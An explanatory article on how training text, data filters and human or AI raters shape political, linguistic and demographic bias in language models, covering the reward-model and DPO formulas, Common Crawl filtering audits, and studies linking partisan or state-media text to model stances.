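# How training text and the choice of raters bias language models

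## How are chatbots trained, and what counts as bias?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers build in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the internet. The result is called a base model. Post-training is everything developers do after that to turn the base model into an assistant, and much of it relies on judgements of which answer is better. Particular people wrote the pretraining text, and particular people, or models used in their place, make the judgements. Researchers who study bias in language models ask how much of these people's outlook ends up in the finished chatbot, and how it gets there.

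One contested question, whether the country should admit more immigrants, is enough to follow that route. Here, A is any answer that argues for admitting more people, and B is any answer that argues for admitting fewer.

### From raw text to an assistant

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, published the full recipe for its Olmo 3 models, including the data, so outsiders can see how large each training phase was. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another 100 billion followed in "midtraining", which leans towards code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a final 50 or 100 billion prepared the model for long documents. For the larger model, these phases took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The phases are less distinct than their names suggest, because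 the midtraining text already includes example instructions and worked reasoning.

Given the immigration question, a base model continues the text as similar passages in the collection continue, rather than setting out to answer it. It might produce a newspaper column for A, a forum post for B, or another exam question. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it half the time. Both the people who wrote the text and the developers who decide what to keep shape this stage. Olmo 3's developers chose a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, giving extra weight to text that scored higher on their measures of quality. Views that are common in low-scoring text therefore made up a smaller share of the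 mix than of the pool, even before training started.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account, and describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote the example answers for about 13,000 prompts. If the contractor who gets the immigration question surveys both positions or argues for A, the model learns to do the same. Much of this material now comes from other models, and any slant they have can pass to the model being trained.

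In the next stage, preference training, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. These rankings can reflect the raters' own politics, the instructions about what to value, and the choice of answers on offer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the "chosen" answer is often only better than the alternatives shown. A rater who favours view B but sees two versions of view A can record only which version reads better.

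The rater may also be a model, which is known as AI feedback. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model, describes in unusual detail how its developers handled contested questions. They first had another model, Qwen3-32B, sort prompts by whether they were ideologically controversial. The sorting was 73% accurate when checked against 800 labels from volunteers, who were themselves unanimous on only 52% of items. The developers then added prompts from two other datasets to the controversial set, bringing it to 72,698 prompts, while the uncontroversial set had 380,537. Five models wrote candidate answers to the controversial prompts, some in the voice of invented personas. Qwen3-32B then scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that the developers based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building.

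So the treatment of the immigration question depends first on whether it is classified as controversial, and then on who drafted the charter and how one model applied it. If the question had been classified as uncontroversial, a ready-made reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs would have scored the answers. The developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and among those who took a side, an average of 97.3% approved of each article. That is strong support for principles like "Respectful Communication", but weak evidence that the same residents would agree with the scores for two particular essays on immigration.

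### From judgements to a score

Comparisons are awkward to train on directly, because a model produces far more answers than raters can compare. Developers therefore train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the preference. If raters choose A over B in 70% of comparisons, the odds are 7 to 3, and the natural logarithm of 7/3 is about 0.85, so a reward model that fits these raters scores A about 0.85 higher than B. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

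The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both scores does not change any probability, so a score cannot show that an answer is neutral or acceptable in itself. The formula also does not account for who is judging, so each answer gets one score even when raters disagree.

In the reinforcement learning step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is a number β times the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the answers that the new model gives, a quantity called the KL divergence. The best possible trade-off has a simple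 form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The formula holds because, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires reward − β × log(new/old) to be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation and describes the result as the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and finds that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

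For two answers the same result reads more plainly in log-odds:

new log-odds of A over B = old log-odds + (r_A − r_B)/β

A model's lean from earlier training and its raters' lean add together, and β sets how much weight the raters' lean gets. In a simple example, A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and raters choose A in 70% of comparisons.

| β | How often the trained model gives answer A |
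|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small β lets the score largely determine the model's answers, so a moderate majority among raters becomes near-certainty in the model. The starting point still matters at moderate settings. If the model initially gave answer A only 10% of the time, the same raters' preferences raise that to just 21% at β = 1. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the raters think of it.

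The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Apertus used percentile ranks between 0 and 1 as rewards, with an average effective β of about 0.03. At that setting, if one answer ranks ten percentile points above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 28 at the optimum.

Real training does not reach the optimum exactly, and the shortfall can make matters worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that mark each output only as valid or invalid. It predicts that when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β will drive the model towards a few high-scoring outputs, losing the base model's variety. If the same happened with the immigration question, the model would write much the same essay every time.

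Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round: the reward of an answer equals β × log(new probability/old probability), plus a term that is identical for all answers to the same question. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β log(new_A/old_A) − β log(new_B/old_B))))

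Every term on the right-hand side is now a probability that the language model itself assigns, so developers can adjust the model directly until its shifts away from the starting model fit the raters' choices. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order lead to larger corrections. This method needs no reward model, but the raters' comparisons are still the only training signal. *Apertus* notes that the method can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, because it fixes only the gap between them. This can push the model towards text unlike anything in the training pairs.

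Comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the field has grown from RLHF into a broader set of post-training methods. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but for questions that no program can check, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, developers may reward a written ideal instead. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. That trait favours an answer that sets out both positions over either A or B, and the outlook that enters the model is that of the people who wrote the trait.

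### Three meanings of bias

Suppose the finished model argues for position A in 70% of its answers. Whether that counts as bias depends on what the 70% is compared with, and studies use at least three different comparisons.

Many measures of bias compare a model's answers with those of a reference population. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* presents OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' answers with public opinion polls. If a model favours answer A 70% of the time and 70% of the public does too, the model shows no bias in this sense; if only 40% of the public does, it shows a good deal. The result depends on the choice of population and questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Agreement was highest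 with members on the left and fell towards the right. But when Barmettler put 48 real Swiss referenda to nine leading models, they looked centrist. Two of them voted No on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like caution about change than a political slant.

Stereotyping, by contrast, means that the model treats or describes people differently because of the group they belong to. It would show up if the model argued for A when the user's name is José and for B when it is John, whatever the overall split. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) measures a model's own agreement with political propositions separately from how much its answers change when stereotypes are involved.

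In the remaining sense, bias is a departure from a standard such as truth or even-handedness, and measuring it doesn't require polls. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses objectivity as the standard and tests for five kinds of failure, including one-sided coverage and political opinions the model presents as its own. An answer can fail even if every fact in it is correct. Anthropic instead asks a model for help with the same topic from two opposing sides and checks whether the responses are equally good. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other scores low.

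These standards can conflict. Under the definition in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which draws on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, a text should present viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe views. A text that gives a fringe view equal room could therefore satisfy Anthropic's test but not this definition. The measures within Anthropic's evaluation also diverge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%, yet the two acknowledged opposing views about equally often, in 35% and 31% of answers. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the grader, though grades from OpenAI's GPT-5 matched that model's even-handedness grades 92% of the time.

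The same model can be unbiased by one definition and badly biased by another. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked four models from 2024 to invent profiles of people, including their politics. When the prompt stated a race, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini made 96% of white people, 96% of Hispanic people and 100% of Asian people liberal. It treated the groups almost identically, so it did not stereotype by race, but its profiles were a very inaccurate picture of the American population. Cohere's command-r-plus did stereotype, making 60% of white people and no Black people conservative. But the real-world shares the paper used for comparison also differ by race, so no model could match them and still describe every group alike. A model that treats groups alike on one trait may also stereotype on another. Given only names, gpt-4o-mini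 made 80% of its white profiles Jewish and 46% of its Black profiles Muslim.

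## Whose writing fills the training text?

A base model's output depends on who wrote its training text. Most open collections of such text start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose crawler program visits web pages and saves copies. The crawler gathered 2.16 billion pages for October 2026. Developers then sort the pages by language, delete near-copies, block certain addresses and words, and keep pages that score well on some measure of quality.

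Filtering removes most of the crawled text. The best-documented early case is C4, which Google built from the April 2019 crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 1.4 trillion tokens of English in that crawl and 156 billion in C4, or about 11% of the total.

### What the crawler finds

Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners state which programs may visit. It also avoids overloading servers, which tends to leave the most prominent sites under-represented, according to notes on Common Crawl's statistics hosted on Hugging Face. More owners now refuse access. *FineWeb-Edu* is a collection of pages that a classifier scored as educational. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) traced over 20% of its pre-2024 tokens to domains that had blocked the crawler from those pages by August 2025.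 Although the blocks have removed particular publishers, the share of crawled text that counts as educational has risen from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, 45% of pages have .com or .net addresses, which could belong to anyone. European addresses account for 29.7%, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.6%. Among pages whose address points to a continent, about two-thirds are European and just over 1% are African, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa.

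Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 web addresses from C4. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian newspaper can rent a server in America.

### Which languages remain

Common Crawl identifies the language of each page with a program that recognises 160 languages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table gives figures from *Apertus* for FineWeb-2, a large open collection of web text in languages other than English.

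| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | FineWeb-2 documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | – |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese are more over-represented relative to their numbers of speakers. English's share of pages is 2.3 times its share of speakers, while the ratio is more than 3.5 for German and Japanese and about a sixth for Arabic. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives similar shares for the July 2026 crawl, with 40.6% for English, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic.

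Part of the Arabic shortfall may come from the labelling. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, argues that the language-detection program probably misses much Arabic because of its dialects and script. A language can also be underrepresented because its speakers write online in another one. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but accounts for only 0.010% of pages, because people in the Philippines mostly use English online. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) provides a test set in 109 languages for checking detectors against real web pages.

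Many developers then keep only English text. C4 kept a page only if a detector gave it at least a 0.99 probability of being English. FineWeb, Hugging Face's English collection, uses a threshold of 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). DCLM and Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, are also mainly English. A strict threshold is likely to exclude pages that mix languages or use varieties of English that were rare in the detector's training data.

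In small languages, a few publishers can supply much of the training text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the FineWeb-2 training collection, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, mostly from outlets that governments control. The share is only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, because those languages have much more text from other sources.

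FineWeb's developers delete near-identical pages within each crawl but not across crawls, which favours long-lived sites over short-lived ones. A news agency story that 200 sites copied in one month is reduced to one or a few copies, while a page that stays online for years can enter the dataset again with every crawl.

### What blocklists remove

Some blocklists contain web addresses. The developers of OSCAR, a multilingual collection, filtered adult pages with a list that schools use to control internet access. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, and *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) notes that these include several social networks where users may post adult material. Blocking such a network removes everything its users wrote, on any subject.

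C4's developers also removed every document that contained even one word from a list that other people had compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this filter, and their counts imply that the filter removed 8% of documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. They also grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups, and other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

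Of the identity terms, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, including discussions of same-sex marriage. The rest of the sample was the kind of text the list was meant to catch.

To find out whose English the list removed, they used a statistical model of American dialects that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Yet African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished C4. Judging by the removal rate, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, so most of the scarcity must have another cause. The dialect may be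 rare on web pages, other filters may remove it, or the dialect model, trained on tweets, may fail to recognise it in longer prose.

Later audits support the finding that word lists affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, matched names in English pages from August 2024 to a public database of people, then ran seven filters over the pages. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Classifiers for toxic language removed less than 1% of mentions of any group, though usually more of women than of men. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, so some of the difference comes from filtering out pornography. Western men made up two-thirds of the people named before any filtering, although the database also over-represents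 them.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. C4's list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, and 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. But these rates cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so they show how the list's decisions differ between groups but are weak evidence of what share of all mentions it removes. The most striking rate, 99% for sentences mentioning Central Americans, has the same limit. A toxicity classifier from the first Dolma collection flagged only 8% of those sentences.

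### What counts as good writing

Quality filters remove far more text than blocklists do. OpenAI filtered the web crawl for GPT-3, released in 2020, with a classifier trained to distinguish random crawled pages from books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. The more a page resembled the favoured sources, the more likely it was to be kept. The people who write and choose those sources therefore influence what other writing gets in.

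The writers are a narrow group. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that Wikipedia has a lasting gender imbalance among its editors, that few of them come from rural areas, and that a small number of people write most of the content. The paper also cites 2016 figures in which 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 43% to 19%. Reddit users also helped select the training text, because OpenAI collected pages that had received at least three upvotes there. In a public copy of that collection, 1% of the sites supply 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top.

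Gururangan and colleagues then rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The same genre, written in many different places, made it possible to compare scores with local conditions. For 968 schools they had enough data to separate the factors statistically:

- A newspaper in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county, other things being equal.
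- An increase of 17 points in the share of local adults with a degree went with an increase of 1 point in the average score.
- A doubling of local home values also went with an increase of 1 point.

All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter did not simply sort newspapers by wealth. An article's subject mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored alike, and prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

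More recent filters select pages for their educational value. To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a Llama 3 model rate sample pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to copy the ratings. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 reduces FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. DCLM's developers also select text with a classifier.

This approach still rewards a style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and across three such classifiers the rewriting moved roughly 5–7% of pages above the threshold. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested, and some subjects, such as science, started with much higher scores than others. Part of the problem lies in the original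 ratings. On 100 pages, students who followed the same instructions as the Llama model gave scores 0.77 points lower. The researchers had picked pages on which style made the most difference, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. They did not examine who wrote the pages, but people who write personally or informally are likely to score lower, much as the school newspapers that used "I" did.

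Filters that work in English can also fail in other languages. *Fanar* (2025), the report on an Arabic-centred AI system, shows a high-quality Arabic article that a C4 rule rejected. The system's developers built their own educational classifier for Arabic, using the same instructions as FineWeb-Edu.

### The case for filtering

Raw crawl text is full of copied privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. Selecting for quality does not reliably remove the harmful text, so developers who want less abuse in the training text need to filter for it directly. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, a classifier modelled on pages Reddit users had linked to discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters had marked as harmful.

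Removing abusive text can both help and harm the groups it describes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked two linguistics interns to judge the harm of keeping and of removing each of 500 sentences. The interns would have removed sentences that reduced women to their race or treated sex workers as goods. They would have kept others because removing them would make sex workers invisible or lose medical advice. Overall, they would have kept 88.5% of what the four pretraining filters flagged, but this figure is only a rough guide because there were just two judges and the sample was weighted towards disputed sentences. They also wanted to keep a passage accusing Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters, which none of the filters had flagged.

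Filtering can also affect what a model can do. Stranisci and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that removing toxic text makes models produce less unsafe output but lowers their scores on standard tests. They also report that filtering by identity terms can make models work less well for the people those terms describe.

Blocklists can't catch some of the other harms. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues found a smaller gap in C4's *New York Times* articles and none in its Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of publishers affects this gap more than the removal of words does.

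### Does more text bring in more people?

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse. Access to the internet is uneven. Among people online, some write far more than others, and harassment drives some away from the large sites. Crawlers collect more from well-linked sites than from isolated ones, and filters then remove text from communities whose vocabulary overlaps with pornography or abuse. Each stage favours much the same people, so collecting more text the same way mostly adds more of their writing.

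*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) audited FineWeb by culture, language and region, first using a sample with about one-fiftieth of the English text, then the full collection. The additional English filled gaps in coverage of whole regions such as the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa. But the main languages of those three regions other than English still supplied at most 5% of the documents covering them. English is a local language in much of the Caribbean and Oceania, so residents probably wrote some of the added text and outsiders the rest.

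The regional mix in Common Crawl can change without the archives getting larger. Its archives from 2015 hold between 1.3 and 2.1 billion pages each, about as many as the archive of October 2026. Between 2015 and October 2026, the share of Asian addresses rose from 0.8% to 8.9%, and that of African addresses from 0.17% to 0.61%. Some of this shift reflects changes in the web itself.

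## How does a slant in the text become a slant in the model?

A model's prediction is a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining penalises each prediction by −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model to make the average penalty as small as possible. Suppose that after a certain opening, a fraction p of texts go on to argue for view A and the rest for view B. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average penalty is:

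−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only when q = p. The model therefore does best by matching the proportions in the text, whether or not they reflect the facts or public opinion.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled Dolma 3, the text collection used to train Olmo 3, and classified 3.84% of the documents as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. A model that copied those proportions would lean left in 3.84/(3.84 + 2.17), or about 64%, of its partisan continuations, but about 94% of all its continuations would not be partisan. This calculation weights every document equally, although longer ones supply more tokens, and it assumes that the prompt contains no clue about who is writing.

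Most prompts give hints about the political slant of the text to follow. American conservatives often say "death tax" where liberals say "estate tax". Suppose right-leaning documents use "death tax" ten times as often as left-leaning ones. A prompt containing the phrase then cuts the odds of a left-leaning continuation from 1.77 to 0.177, and the probability from 64% to 15%. The same model can give one user a left-leaning continuation and another a right-leaning one while faithfully imitating its training text both times.

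The language of the prompt is an even broader hint, because each language is written largely by different people. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gives the example of the war in Ukraine, where Russian media emphasise who actually controls a territory and Ukrainian media emphasise its internationally recognised status. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) asked several models the questions from a German voting-advice tool and found that the language of the prompt affected their political answers. Dialect in a prompt can also lead a model to repeat the prejudices of the texts where that dialect appears.

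A slant can also grow when a program picks words from the model's probabilities, depending on a setting called temperature. With only two possible answers, a temperature of 1 keeps a 64% lean at 64%, 0.5 raises it to 76%, and 0 raises it to 100% because the program always picks the likelier answer. Researchers often test models at temperature 0 to get repeatable results, which can make a mild lean look total.

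### Counting the politics in training text

Ceron and colleagues first posted their study in September 2025 and have since revised it. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families whose training collections do not overlap. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other collections, leaving out code, mathematics and text that was not in English.

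Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document took the other model's label. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the document took Gemma's.

| Training text | Stage | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model's stances (95% interval) |
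|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
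| DPO mix | Olmo 3 preference training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The post-training sets contain less political text than the pretraining sets, but their political text is more lopsided.

The classifier is known to miss a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 partisan documents from Dolma, it found 81% and 89%. Correcting for these misses alone would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3.

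False alarms are harder to estimate because the 145 test documents included no neutral ones, whereas most of the real sample is neutral. If the classifier wrongly marked 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of all the documents it marked as left-leaning.

As a second check, the researchers looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. These figures support the direction of the imbalance but are weak evidence of its size. The list of outlets, drawn from the most-visited American news sites, had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and the count covered only documents the classifier had already marked as partisan.

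To compare the text with the models, the researchers needed stances on particular policies. They chose eight:

- expanded environmental protection
- expanded social welfare
- a liberal society (civil rights and equality)
- an open foreign policy
- a liberal economic policy (free markets)
- a restrictive financial policy (spending cuts)
- a restrictive migration policy
- law and order

GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. A collection's stance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum, so it runs from −1 to 1. On 200 documents that two people had also labelled, GPT-5.4 mini's stance labels had an average precision of 77%, and it found 88% of the stances.

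The researchers measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries. They made 72 versions of each statement by varying the wording and the instructions, and collected 30 answers to each. The models' answers mostly supported the first four policies and opposed free markets, spending cuts and limits on migration, but showed little preference on law and order. On migration, Olmo 3's and Falcon2's answers leaned towards view A of the immigration example, while Pythia's leaned slightly towards view B. Across seven pairings of a model with its training text, the correlation between the model's stances and the text's averaged 0.88.

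### What could produce a correlation of 0.88?

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy, so the intervals are wide. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, so they are not independent confirmations.

The wording of the policies also raises the correlation. Support for four of them counts as left-leaning, and support for the other four counts as right-leaning. If a text and a model both lean left, they will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, which alone produces a high correlation. A stricter test would score every policy in the same direction and check whether the model leans furthest left on the issues where its text does. Law and order is slight evidence that it might, since both the text and most of the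 models are close to neutral there.

The correlation also cannot show that a model took its stances from its own training text. The four pretraining collections correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, so Olmo 3's answers would probably match Falcon2's text almost as well as its own. In addition, models trained on similar web text did all the large-scale labelling. If they treat some left-leaning positions as neutral, as their errors on news articles suggest, their labels share part of the slant they are supposed to measure.

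Finally, Ceron and colleagues did not alter any training data. They describe the link as an association and say that changing the text might not change the model in proportion. The Olmo 3 base model already takes the same sides as the finished model, which is consistent with the slant starting in pretraining, but showing that the text causes the slant would require an experiment that changes the text.

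### Changing the text

Feng, Park and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). After removing text that a classifier marked as hateful, they continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, each from news sites and from Reddit. They scored the models before and after this training on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

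Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. The largest effect came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which shifted RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model's scores to the ends of the scale.

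The shifts also affected practical tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the versions previously trained on left-leaning text were up to about two points better at recognising it when it targeted Black or LGBTQ+ people. In a separate test on misinformation, models were more lenient towards outlets that shared their slant.

The Political Compass is a crude measure of political bias. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested eleven models with 30 variants of each prompt and found that the questionnaire exaggerates the bias of some models. This exaggeration could inflate the shifts that Feng and colleagues found, but it is less likely to explain why left-leaning and right-leaning text moved the models in opposite directions.

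A slant on one subject can spread to others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 200 one-sided examples about economics, and the models' answers on criminal justice, the environment and education shifted as well. Mixing in 200 neutral examples, such as programming questions, roughly halved the shift in the model trained on left-leaning examples. One plausible explanation is that a writer's view of taxes helps predict their view of prisons in ordinary text, so a model that learns to write like a certain kind of economist may also learn the views on other subjects that usually go with it.

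### State media in the training text

Governments can slant training text on a much larger scale. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched CulturaX, an open collection derived from Common Crawl, for word sequences that overlapped with these articles.

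About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of this material.

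The researchers then tested the effect of such text on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from the state-controlled press on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all versions on the same English instructions and used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a version that had no extra pretraining.

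After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were the more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The effect carried over strongly to prompts in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and less strongly to Korean.

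Because the versions differed only in their extra text, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. But it probably overstates the effect in commercial models. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. Llama 2 also had little other Chinese text to dilute them. The 80% figure measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

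Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then compared the answers in translation, without knowing which language each prompt was in. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

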